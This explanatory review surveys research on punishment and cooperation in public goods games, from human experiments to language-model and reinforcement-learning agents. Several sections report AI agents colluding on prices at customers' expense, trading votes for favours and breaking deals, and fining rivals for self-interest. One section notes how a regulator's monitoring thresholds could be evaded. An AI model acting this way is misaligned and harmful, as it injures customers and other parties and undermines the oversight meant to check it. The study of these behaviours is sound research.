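Reinforcement learning can change how a language model responds to punishment even if its training includes no punishment game. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, all rewarded for the team's result. Its 147 training environments included tasks such as building software. At several points during training, they tested the model in social dilemmas it had not trained on.

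Agents contributed 94 to 97 percent of their tokens throughout training when the game included a punishment stage. Without that stage, contributions rose to 81 percent at training step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered to between 50 and 53 percent by the end. From step 150 on, no agent contributed in the final round of 71 percent of the games without punishment.

This is stronger evidence than Llama's high contributions that punishment can sustain cooperation among language-model agents, because the same model contributed much less without punishment, and a fixed tendency to contribute cannot explain that difference. But we can't tell from contributions alone how often agents fined one another, whom they fined or what they earned. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recreates Fehr and Gächter's game with four language models and counts punishments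 as well as contributions, so its method could supply some of this information.

The same training also changed how willing agents were to harm outsiders. In another game, agents could keep tokens, share them or spend them to harm a rival team. The share they spent on harm fell from 56 percent at training step 50 to about 2 percent around steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10 and 12 percent. Agents kept many of the tokens they no longer spent this way.

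No published study appears to have trained a language model over repeated rounds in which agents can fine one another, see who fined them, and respond. Such training could weaken habits the model learned from human text, such as retaliating when it gains nothing, or strengthen them if retaliation made other agents back down. Testing the model with the same prompts and payoffs before and after training would show which habits changed.

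## When the rule enforced is misread, disputed or harmful

A fine helps a group only if it falls on someone who broke a rule worth having. Most of the experiments described so far make this easy, because players see exactly what everyone contributed and every contribution makes the group richer. Elsewhere, punishers can misread what someone did, disagree with the target about what was fair, or agree with the target on a rule that does harm. These problems don't require spite or revenge, so agents without emotions can have them too.

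### How one misreading spreads

Two players who use tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move, will cooperate forever if they start by cooperating and never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each misreads the other's last move with a small probability *e* and copies what it thinks it saw. If each player cooperated with probability *p* in the last round, the probability that it cooperates in this one is

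new *p* = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*)

The first term covers cooperation that the player read correctly, and the second covers defection that it mistook for cooperation. The probability stops changing only when *p* is one half. Starting from full cooperation, after *t* rounds in which a misreading was possible,

*p* = ½ + ½ × (1 − 2*e*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With an error rate of 1 percent, each player has a 91 percent chance of cooperating after 10 rounds, 68 percent after 50 and 57 percent after 100. If errors are rarer, cooperation declines more slowly but eventually to the same level.

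After one misreading, the players take turns defecting. A further error can lead both to defect every round or return both to steady cooperation. In a long game, both players cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and only one defects in the remaining half. If every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the pair's total, they lose half of what they could have gained by always cooperating. Players who sometimes overlook a defection can escape the cycle.

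### Fines based on faulty records

A fine can target one person without ending cooperation with everyone else, so errors might do less harm in a public goods game. Ambrus and Greiner's *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2011) tested this with 339 students at the University of New South Wales. Groups of three stayed together for 50 rounds, which was long enough for fines to raise earnings in the experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton. Each player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and each contributed token returned 0.5 tokens to every member.

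In half of the versions, the computer showed a contribution as free riding 10 percent of the time, but never the reverse, and the players knew the error rate. In some groups, a player could pay one token to take the usual three from another player. In others, one token took away six, and the rest had no fines. The table gives averages per player per round, with losses calculated from contributions and earnings.

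| Records | Fine per token of fee | Contribution | Fees paid | Lost to fees and fines | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No fines | 5.6 | – | – | 22.8 |
| Accurate | 3 | 12.4 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | 6 | 17.6 | 0.48 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Faulty | No fines | 4.0 | – | – | 22.0 |
| Faulty | 3 | 9.6 | 1.45 | 5.7 | 19.1 |
| Faulty | 6 | 16.0 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 23.5 |

With faulty records and the usual fine, players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The heavier fine raised contributions much further, but the fees and fines used up most of the gain. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) therefore describe a U-shaped relationship, in which moderate fines leave groups worse off than no fines or severe ones.

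The left side of the U is less certain than the right. When records were faulty, the difference between the usual fine and no fines was not significant in a direct comparison of group averages (*p* = 0.319), but it was in a regression on all the data. There is stronger evidence that errors lowered earnings under the usual fine (*p* = 0.024).

Weaker deterrence explains little of this damage. A contributor now receives a free rider's fine one time in ten, which shrinks the difference between the expected fines of free riders and contributors by a tenth. Fines about 11 percent larger would make up for that, but players spent more than twice as much on fines as they did with accurate records. Even when all three members of a group contribute, at least one looks like a free rider in 27 percent of rounds. Players also spent about twice as much on fining people whose records showed a contribution.

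The undeserved fines made contributors less likely to contribute in the next round, and larger fines had a larger effect. The effect was smaller when the record had been wrong, perhaps because those players could blame the computer.

Errors matter more as a group becomes more cooperative. With faulty records and the usual fine, the contribution rate in the table was 48 percent, and only about one in twelve apparent free riders had really contributed. If 95 percent of players contributed and the error rate stayed the same, about two in three would have, so fining every apparent free rider would mostly punish cooperators. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, a later study by Ambrus and Greiner (2019), found that letting the group vote on fines raised cooperation and earnings even with faulty records.

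### Learning a rule from its sanctions

A punisher can see an act accurately and still misjudge it by having the wrong rule in mind. Newcomers to a group often have to work out its rules from what others do and what gets them into trouble. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current language models can do this.

The model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a clothes shop, where it has a simple task like ordering at the counter and leaving. The other agents follow a hidden rule, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. All 50 rules are as arbitrary as the pointless taboo that helped the berry-gathering agents learn to punish, so a model cannot rely on manners it learned from human writing. When any agent breaks the rule, a red X that everyone can see immediately appears on that agent.

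The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. Li and colleagues then hold its stated belief about the rule fixed and run new episodes. It passes an episode if it finishes its task without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 passed 55.3 percent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 percent. Four smaller open models passed between 0 and 3.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.7 percent when it was told the rule, so most of its failures came from not having worked the rule out. The human score was 88.0 percent, but this counts only the best performance on each rule.

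The models learned mainly from being punished themselves. Their beliefs improved less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw behavior go unpunished. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It kept this belief through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and gave it up only after it was punished itself.

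If agents learn only from their own fines, a group that uses fines would need to fine its members one by one, whereas people can also learn from a neighbour's fine. Training a small model to choose permitted actions and judge those of others raised its pass rate on new rules of a familiar type from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

NormGym tests whether agents obey a rule, but the model never decides whom to sanction. A model that held the mistaken belief about keeping a distance and could issue fines would have had 173 occasions to fine agents that had done nothing wrong. The sanctions in NormGym were also always correct. It should be harder to infer a rule from sanctions like those in Sydney, some of which fell on the wrong people.

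### When members disagree about what is fair

In the standard public goods game, every member gets the same return from the pot, so equal contributions give equal earnings. When returns differ, equal contributions give unequal earnings. Suppose two members of a group of four get 0.55 tokens from each token in the pot and the other two get 0.25. The group still gains a net 0.6 tokens from each token contributed, but its members could reasonably support either a rule of equal contributions or a rule of equal earnings.

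| Rule | High-return members pay in | Low-return members pay in | High-return members earn | Low-return members earn | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes everything | 20 | 20 | 44 | 20 | 128 |
| Everyone earns the same | 20 | 5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 110 |

The first rule produces the most tokens but leaves low-return members with what they would have had if nobody had contributed. A low-return member who contributes 5 tokens follows the second rule but looks like a free rider under the first. If a high-return member then fines them, they have reason to see the fine as an attack.

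Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, created a normative conflict by giving group members different benefits from the public good. Punishment was then much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud than when everyone benefited equally. In their 2011 working paper, they also report that the possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled all the gains from cooperation.

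One explanation is that guilt no longer holds people back from retaliating. In Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment, few targets who felt guilty retaliated, and someone who believes they paid their fair share has nothing to feel guilty about. In the feud model described earlier, if each retaliation is as strong as the first punishment, raising the chance of retaliation from 25 to 75 percent triples the total harm, from 1.3 to 4 times that of the first punishment.

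Such disagreements can arise without self-interest. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, found that people with no stake in a game also held conflicting views of fair contributions, based on efficiency, equality or equity. Disagreement makes feuds more likely but not inevitable. *Normative Disagreement and Public Good Provision in (Changing) Groups* (2019) describes an experiment that first asked people how members with unequal returns should contribute, then sorted them into groups that agreed or disagreed. Otten (2023), in *Cooperation in changing groups*, concludes that unequal groups cooperate despite such disagreements.

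### Cooperation that rests on threats

Companies may soon deploy agents that negotiate or share resources with agents from other companies. Designers could train these agents to punish each other for defecting. If the threat of punishment deters defection, neither agent has to carry it out.

One such method, by Lerer and Peysakhovich, trains two policies for each agent before deployment. The agent follows a cooperative policy until it detects that its partner has departed from that policy, then switches to a punishment policy. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents that are still learning when they meet. Their method depends on a welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome by how good it is for both agents together. The simplest welfare function adds up the two agents' rewards.

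Each agent trains one network to maximise the welfare function and another to minimise its partner's reward. In each block of time, the agent cooperates if its partner followed the cooperative learning procedure in the previous block. Otherwise, it punishes the partner for one block and then checks again. Clifton and Riché limit the punishment so that it deters without continuing forever.

Under certain conditions, neither company can provably gain by deploying a different learning algorithm while the other uses this one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents using this algorithm ended up cooperating, and each scored −1 point a round. When an ordinary learner was paired with one of them, both ended up defecting and scored −2 points a round, so the ordinary learner's owner would have done better to deploy the cooperative algorithm.

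The proof assumes that each agent can verify what procedure the other is following. In the experiments, agents had to infer it from the other's actions with a statistical test, so they could mistake an unusual run of honest behaviour for a defection. The companies must also agree on the welfare function beforehand. Otherwise, one agent can punish another for faithfully following a different idea of fairness.

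In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when designers train agents separately and choose different welfare functions. One of their games has these payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

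An agent that maximises the total prefers B, which gives 5 points in all. An agent that also cares about equality prefers S. If each insists on its own choice, they fail to coordinate and both get nothing. Neither is trying to exploit the other, and in this game neither treats the other's choice as a defection.

In a second game, the disagreement did lead to punishment. Two agents collect coins on a grid. They have to pick up one kind together, and it benefits one agent more than the other. Each agent can also pick up coins of its own colour alone. The total is highest when the agents always collect the joint coins together, but it is fairer if the disadvantaged agent sometimes takes a coin for itself. An agent trained to maximise the total classified some of its partner's attempts at fairness as defection and punished them.

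Separately trained agents typically cooperated in games with only one sensible way to cooperate. In the two games with competing standards, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they did not. People with unequal returns have the same problem, but the agents punish because of a rule in their design, not out of anger.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. When an agent sees its partner following another function on the agent's own list, it chooses again from that list. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function on the list. In the first game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

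This flexibility can be exploited, because an agent willing to follow either standard ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Each company therefore has a reason to keep its list short, and if both do, the lists may not overlap. The agents in these tests knew each other's rewards exactly. Real companies might hide theirs, which would make it harder to tell a different idea of fairness from an excuse for taking more.

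### Punishment can keep almost any rule in place

A rule can be bad even if everyone agrees on it. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour once it is common, whether or not it benefits the group.

Punishment deters members from breaking a rule when they would lose more by refusing than by obeying, whether or not obeying benefits the group. Suppose a group of four has a rule that every member must destroy 5 tokens a round. If the other three each spend 2 tokens to fine anyone who refuses, a member who refuses loses 18 tokens and one who obeys loses 5. Everyone obeys, and the group destroys 20 tokens a round with no benefit.

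Second-order free riding, in which members leave the punishing to others, should undermine such a rule. Boyd and Richerson's "moralistic" strategy prevents this by punishing those who fail to punish as well as those who break the rule. A member that doesn't help fine a rule-breaker saves 2 tokens, but loses 12 if the other two punishers fine it for staying out. Because everyone obeys, members rarely have to pay the fee for fining.

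The result explains how a harmful rule can last, but not how it starts. It can start by chance, as when some of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents settled on planting blue berries, which none of them preferred. People also maintain harmful rules. In an experiment reported in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), players' preferences gradually shifted until the established behaviour no longer suited them. Many groups kept to it, even when the players themselves set the penalty for not conforming, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned the old norm when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain from changing.

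### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

A rule can also benefit the group that enforces it while harming everyone else. For example, two shops that both keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning algorithms set prices for simulated competing firms. Each algorithm learned only from its own firm's profit and could not communicate with its rivals. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

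Unlike most of the learners described earlier, these did not need an extra reward for punishing. They could detect a price cut because they remembered recent prices, and matching a rival's cut wins back some customers immediately. Their punishment is therefore more like the extra output of Yao and colleagues' Gemini agents than like a fine.

Later papers differ on how often high prices depend on punishment. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that high prices can result when algorithms stop exploring too early and never discover that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model agents also reached high prices quickly and without instructions to collude, partly because of concerns about price wars. Small changes in prompt wording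 substantially changed the prices.

Evidence from real markets is consistent with collusion but less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so the study cannot show whether punishment kept margins high.

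### Rules from an optimiser and rules from the agents

Designers can also impose a harmful rule by accident if a rule that once helped stays in force after conditions change. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that an optimiser found with rules that agents wrote for themselves. All the agents used the language model GPT-OSS-120B.

In the public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds and could fine one another at the one-to-three rate. The program multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally. Every ten rounds, it eliminated the poorest agent. Some groups had no rules. In others, each agent could propose up to two rule changes every ten rounds, and the group adopted those that a majority supported.

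The remaining groups received rules from an automated search, which had repeatedly rewritten a set of rules, run the game with them and kept those that scored well. These rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to spend one token on fining anyone who had contributed less, and to announce each round that they would contribute fully. Groups with these rules scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own and 0.34 for groups without any. The search also produced the best results in a game about gathering resources, but neither the search nor letting groups write their own rules helped in a trading game.

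None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Instead, 29 adopted penalties for an authority to impose, such as a smaller share of resources for low contributors. The simulation included no such authority, so each agent decided for itself whether to comply. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members.

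The comparison supports this less strongly than the count of 30 suggests. Only ten of the groups played the public goods game, the one game with an explicit action for paying to punish. The search also had more prompting than the agents did. Its instructions explained the free-rider problem, and an evaluator considered whether the rules resisted free riding and used punishment strategically. The agents' instructions for proposing rules mentioned neither free riding nor strategic punishment, although their description of the game did include punishment.

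Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the optimised rules. At 1.0, contributing doesn't change the group's total tokens. At 0.75, the group loses a quarter of a token for each one contributed, so it does best if nobody contributes. The last two columns below are estimates from the published scores and wealth.

| Multiplier | Rules | Score | Share of tokens contributed | Tokens spent on fines per game |
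|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.332 | 14% | 55 |
| 1.5 | Agents' own | 0.380 | 34% | 20 |
| 1.5 | Optimised | 0.470 | 97% | Under 5 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.422 | – | 58 |
| 1.0 | Agents' own | 0.465 | – | 12 |
| 1.0 | Optimised | 0.475 | – | About 0 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 1% | 72 |
| 0.75 | Agents' own | 0.536 | 35% | 16 |
| 0.75 | Optimised | 0.477 | 99% | About 0 |

The optimised rules went from best to worst because the agents kept obeying them. The score does not show how much they lost, because it always measures wealth relative to what full contribution would have produced. With the optimised rules, an agent still in the game earned about 14.8 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 and 7.5 at 0.75. It would have kept 10 by contributing nothing.

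It is less clear that peer punishment kept agents following the harmful rule. Agents with the optimised rules almost never fined anyone. The threat of fines may have made them comply, or they may simply have followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. The study did not test that instruction without a rule about fines, which would have separated the two explanations.

The estimates also contradict the paper's appendix, which records no spending on punishment in any public goods run. At a multiplier of 1.5, contributing can only add tokens, so a group that never fined anyone would have at least half the benchmark wealth. Groups without rules averaged 47 percent, so some tokens must have been destroyed. The score's small deduction for tokens spent on fines matches the size of the missing wealth.

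Agents that never proposed peer punishment seem to have used it. They may not have been trying to enforce cooperation. The program eliminated the poorest agent, so an agent could gain by fining a close rival, regardless of how much that rival contributed.

Niranjani and colleagues credit the agents' own rules with adapting to the changed incentives, because groups with these rules outscored groups without rules at every multiplier. But the groups with their own rules are estimated to have contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing created value or destroyed it. Groups without rules adapted better, cutting their contributions almost to zero at a multiplier of 0.75, where contributing destroyed value. They still scored lower because they spent over four times as much on fines.

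## Limiting who may punish

In ordinary peer punishment, any member of a group may fine any other for any reason, so free riders can fine contributors and targets can retaliate against their punishers. A group can limit this by ruling out certain targets, requiring several members to agree on a fine, or handing punishment to an outsider or an authority. These limits prevent some of the failures described so far, but they leave others and sometimes create new ones.

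### Voting on whom to fine

*Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005) reports an experiment in which 160 students at Brown University voted on whom their group could fine. The students stayed in the same groups of four for 30 rounds. Each received 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar contributed to the group returned 40 cents to each member. A punisher paid 25 cents to take a dollar from another member. Players never learned who had fined them.

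Members voted separately on whether to allow fines on people whose contribution that round was below, equal to, or above the group's average. A tie counted as a no. Half the groups first played three rounds without fines and three in which anyone could fine anyone, then voted every eight rounds. The other half voted before the first round and every six rounds after that.

| Fines the group allowed | Number of group votes |
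|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| On below-average contributors only | 98 |
| On average and below-average contributors | 4 |
| On average contributors only | 2 |
| On above-average contributors | 0 |

Of the 640 individual votes on whether to allow fines on high contributors, 111 were in favour. Low contributors were more likely than others to vote in favour, but supporters never won a majority. Many groups banned all fines in their first vote, but by the last vote nearly all allowed fines on low contributors.

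When anyone could fine anyone, 28 percent of punishments fell on above-average contributors. Ertan and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar these players contributed drew 38 cents in fines, on top of the 60 cents it cost to contribute. The restriction that groups voted for removed those fines. Below-average contributors saved 60 cents for each dollar they held back but drew roughly a dollar in fines, so they gained by raising their contributions to the average. *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009), the published version, ranks the resulting cooperation and efficiency among the highest in the literature.

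The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the restriction. Groups always played with unrestricted fines first, and for only three rounds, so players had less experience in those rounds. Groups also chose the restriction themselves, and people may follow a rule more willingly if they voted for it. To separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the vote, researchers would have to impose the same restriction on some groups without a vote.

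Under this rule, nobody has a reason to contribute more than the average. If all four members contribute 2 dollars, nobody is below average and the group cannot fine anyone. The rule also doesn't protect against faulty records, because a contributor wrongly recorded as a free rider appears to be below the average and can be fined. When members get different returns from the pot, the rule favors those who want equal contributions. Punishers still pay their own fees, so each can leave the punishing to the others.

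### Fines that need agreement

A group can also allow a fine only when two or more members support it. Suppose two players independently decide whether to fine, each fining a free rider with probability *p* and a cooperator with probability *c*. If both must agree, the probabilities fall to *p*² and *c*². As long as *p* is larger than *c*, the rule removes a greater share of the antisocial fines than of the deserved ones, but it removes many of both.

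In the first experiment of *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019), players who had cooperated fined 24.0 percent of free riders and 5.5 percent of other cooperators. If two such players had to agree on each fine and decided independently, they would fine 5.8 percent of free riders and 0.3 percent of cooperators. The rate for free riders would then be about 19 times the rate for cooperators, up from about 4 times, but a free rider's expected fine would drop by three quarters.

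When deciding whether to punish, people consider whether others will. Molleman and colleagues put 4,320 people in groups of three, where each chose once whether to cooperate. Two members could then each pay 1 unit to take 3 from the third. Each stated in advance whether they would punish if the other punisher did, and whether they would if the other did not. Among the 584 people who punished in at least one of these cases, 43 percent punished only if the other did, 32 percent punished either way, and 25 percent punished only if the other did not.

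These figures describe a preference, because no player in the experiment needed another's consent to punish. In the first experiment, 79 percent of potential punishers never punished, so only about one in ten potential punishers was willing to join a fine but not to impose one alone.

People who punish only when others do need someone else to punish first. *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) models a population in which some people always punish defectors, others do so only when cooperation or punishment is common, and nobody can fine a cooperator. In the simplest case, cooperation prevails in the long run if the share who always punish, plus half the share who punish conditionally, exceeds one half. For example, if 30 percent always punish, more than 40 percent must punish conditionally.

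Experiments that did require agreement have had mixed results. In *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, contributions were highest when individuals could punish alone, lower when a majority had to agree, and lowest when the decision had to be unanimous. Groups often failed to agree. In Ambrus and Greiner's later experiment, groups that voted on fines did better than groups whose members fined individually. Requiring agreement probably helps more when there are many mistaken fines to block, and less when members struggle to agree.

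An agreement rule can also reduce second-order free riding. In the earlier example, without the rule, one of the three punishers could drop out and the free rider would still lose 12 tokens. If all three must agree to the fine, one punisher who drops out cancels it, and the free rider keeps all 44 tokens. In a group that stays together, that punisher saves a fee of 2 tokens but may lose the 8 tokens a round that a reformed free rider would bring. The rule also lets a single ally of the free rider block the fine.

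### Punishment by outsiders

Targets may retaliate less when the punisher has no stake. *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Munoz and Nikiforakis, 2023) compared punishment by the victim of an act with punishment by an unaffected third party, keeping the payoffs the same. Punishment by victims was 66.3 percent more likely to provoke counter-punishment, and victims lost 64.6 percent more of their earnings to it. Survey respondents thought victims were much more likely than third parties to have ulterior motives, such as revenge.

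The feud model from earlier can show how this difference affects total harm. If targets retaliate against 25 percent of outsiders' fines, they would retaliate against about 42 percent of victims' fines. If each retaliation is as strong as the fine, the expected total harm is 1.3 times the harm of the first punishment when an outsider imposes it and 1.7 times when a victim does.

Outsiders still face some retaliation. Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) found in a three-person game that many people retaliated against third-party punishment, and that this threat made third parties much less willing to punish. Outsiders also gain nothing when the offender reforms, so they have little reason to pay the fee. Paying them for each fine creates the distrust that Alam and Rai found.

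It is unclear whether artificial agents would retaliate less against outsiders who punish them than against victims who do. If people retaliate less against outsiders because they are less suspicious of outsiders' motives, a reinforcement learner that starts with no idea of motives would not have that reason to hold back. A language model might reproduce the distinction from human writing. Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment with third-party punishment does not answer the question, because its agents could not tell who had punished them.

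### One punisher or a shared fund

If only one member may punish, that member cannot leave punishment to the others. In *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, people in this position punished enough to sustain cooperation. Having a single punisher also keeps fines from adding up to more than deterrence requires. In the earlier example, free riding gains a player 12 tokens, but three uncoordinated punishers took 18. One punisher could spend 5 tokens to take 15, destroying 20 tokens in all instead of 24. However, that punisher would pay the whole fee and end the round with 19 tokens, while the other contributors kept 24.

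The group also depends on that one person's judgement. Ambrus and Greiner found that groups did worse when one member decided on fines than when everyone voted. Incentives can also distort a punisher's judgement. In *Managerial bonuses and subordinate mistreatment* (Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah, 2019), managers competing for an individual bonus were more than twice as likely as managers with no bonus to win to punish subordinates whose effort was fair. The increase did not appear when managers could share the bonus with their subordinates, most of whom then willingly worked as hard as they could.

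A shared fund that punishes in place of individual peers is another form of central punishment, and it spreads the expense. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), players chose between fining free riders themselves and paying in advance into a fund that would do it. Most chose the fund when it also punished people who contributed to the public good but not to the fund.

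That provision blocks second-order free riding, but members pay even when there is nobody to punish. A fund that charges four players 1 token each per round takes 4 tokens a round from a fully cooperative group, whereas the threat of peer punishment would cost that group nothing. Members also keep one another paying, because anyone who stops is fined. As in Boyd and Richerson's model, this pressure could keep a fund going after it stopped being useful.

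People may accept punishment more readily if they can choose whether to live under it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), whose design Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues borrowed, found that players were reluctant at first to join the group with sanctions, but nearly everyone eventually moved there and contributed heavily. Being able to leave gives members some protection against a group that fines contributors, but while they stay, they are exposed to every failure of peer punishment.

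### A regulator in a simulated market

In *Internal vs. External*, groups of language-model agents wrote penalties for an authority to impose, but their simulation had no such authority. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) gave agents one and compared it with peer fines.

Ng and Shen had 18 agents, all using the model DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods without delivering its own. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise their own totals and told them they had no obligation to cooperate. Ng and Shen also added programs that always defected: 4 after round 50, 4 more after round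 100 and 8 more after round 150.

In one version, agents could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from anyone, and everybody learned that the fine had occurred. In another, an automatic regulator checked every agent's last few rounds and acted if the agent had

- defected in more than 40 percent of its trades,
- produced less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row,
- completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, or
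- defected on the same partner at least three times in five rounds.

An offender first received a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round ban from producing and trading. After two rounds without an offense, its status began to improve. Ng and Shen adapted this design from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which proposes "governance graphs" to stop language-model agents from colluding in markets. One program monitors for signs of collusion, and another moves each offender through a fixed sequence of increasing penalties.

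The table gives the average total points per honest agent over the rounds shown. The court heard complaints from victims, who lost 1 point for each complaint they filed. The mediator carried out trades for agents that chose to use it, and if both sides used it, neither could defect.

| Version | Rounds 1–50, no added defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 added defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
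| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer fines | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Three other versions, which used contracts, reputation scores or a choice of trading partners, scored between 1,105 and 1,352. The version with peer fines scored lowest, 43 percent below the version with messages only. The version with a regulator scored 7 percent higher than the messages-only version overall, and 13 percent higher once there were 16 defectors.

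Even in the first 50 rounds, before any of the added defectors arrived, the market with peer fines did much worse than the market with messages only, by about 2.6 points per agent per round. Ng and Shen attribute the failure of peer fines to second-order free riding, but if agents had merely left punishment to others, the two markets should have done about equally well. If fines alone caused the gap, each agent must have spent about 0.65 points a round on them. The option to punish may also have made agents trade less. Since Ng and Shen ran each version only once, part of the gap could be chance.

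The court was also a central authority, and it did far worse than the regulator, so centralising punishment is not enough to make it work. One difference is that victims had to pay to start a court case and risked a 2-point penalty if the court rejected it, while the regulator started cases itself at no cost to anyone. A real regulator would need funding, and its expenses would reduce a lead of only 7 percent.

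The regulator's rules could also fine an honest agent for completing too few trades when other agents refuse to trade with it. A dishonest agent could defect on up to 40 percent of its trades without penalty, as long as it spread the defections among its partners. The added defectors never tried this because they were programmed to defect every time.

Central penalties can also work on reinforcement learners. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms. The agents learned to collude by keeping prices high. When the researchers penalised platforms that charged more than the market average, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

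### Managers with the power to punish

An authority that is itself an agent may use its position for its own benefit. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.32. One agent in each group was the manager. Only it saw what each member had contributed, and it could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from another agent, and each token spent on a reward gave another agent 3. The role was permanent in some groups, went to an election every five rounds in others, and rotated every round in the rest.

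Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of cases without a manager and in 100 percent with one. But in this comparison, only the groups with managers could exchange messages. In another of the experiments, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent, so the manager may have added little.

Groups that mixed five different models, all able to exchange messages, allow a fairer comparison. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in 99 to 100 percent of decisions. Without one, that rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and by only half a point in the mix without it. Managers therefore seem to matter most when a group contains persistent free riders.

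Paying the office-holder 5 tokens a round changed how agents sought the office. The table shows how often, per 100 decisions, they privately offered deals, usually a favour in exchange for a vote.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

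Both sides kept their word in only 18 percent of the deals the researchers could trace. Trading votes for rewards did not necessarily make these groups poorer, even though it looks like corruption. Each reward cost the manager 1 token and gave the recipient 3, so every reward used to buy a vote added 2 tokens to the group's total. High earnings under a manager therefore do not show that it enforced contributions well.

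Secrecy had a smaller effect. When agents could not see who had punished them or why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok went from never breaking a public promise about their contribution to breaking one in 2.0 to 4.3 percent of cases. Each condition had only five runs, so differences this small may not be reliable.

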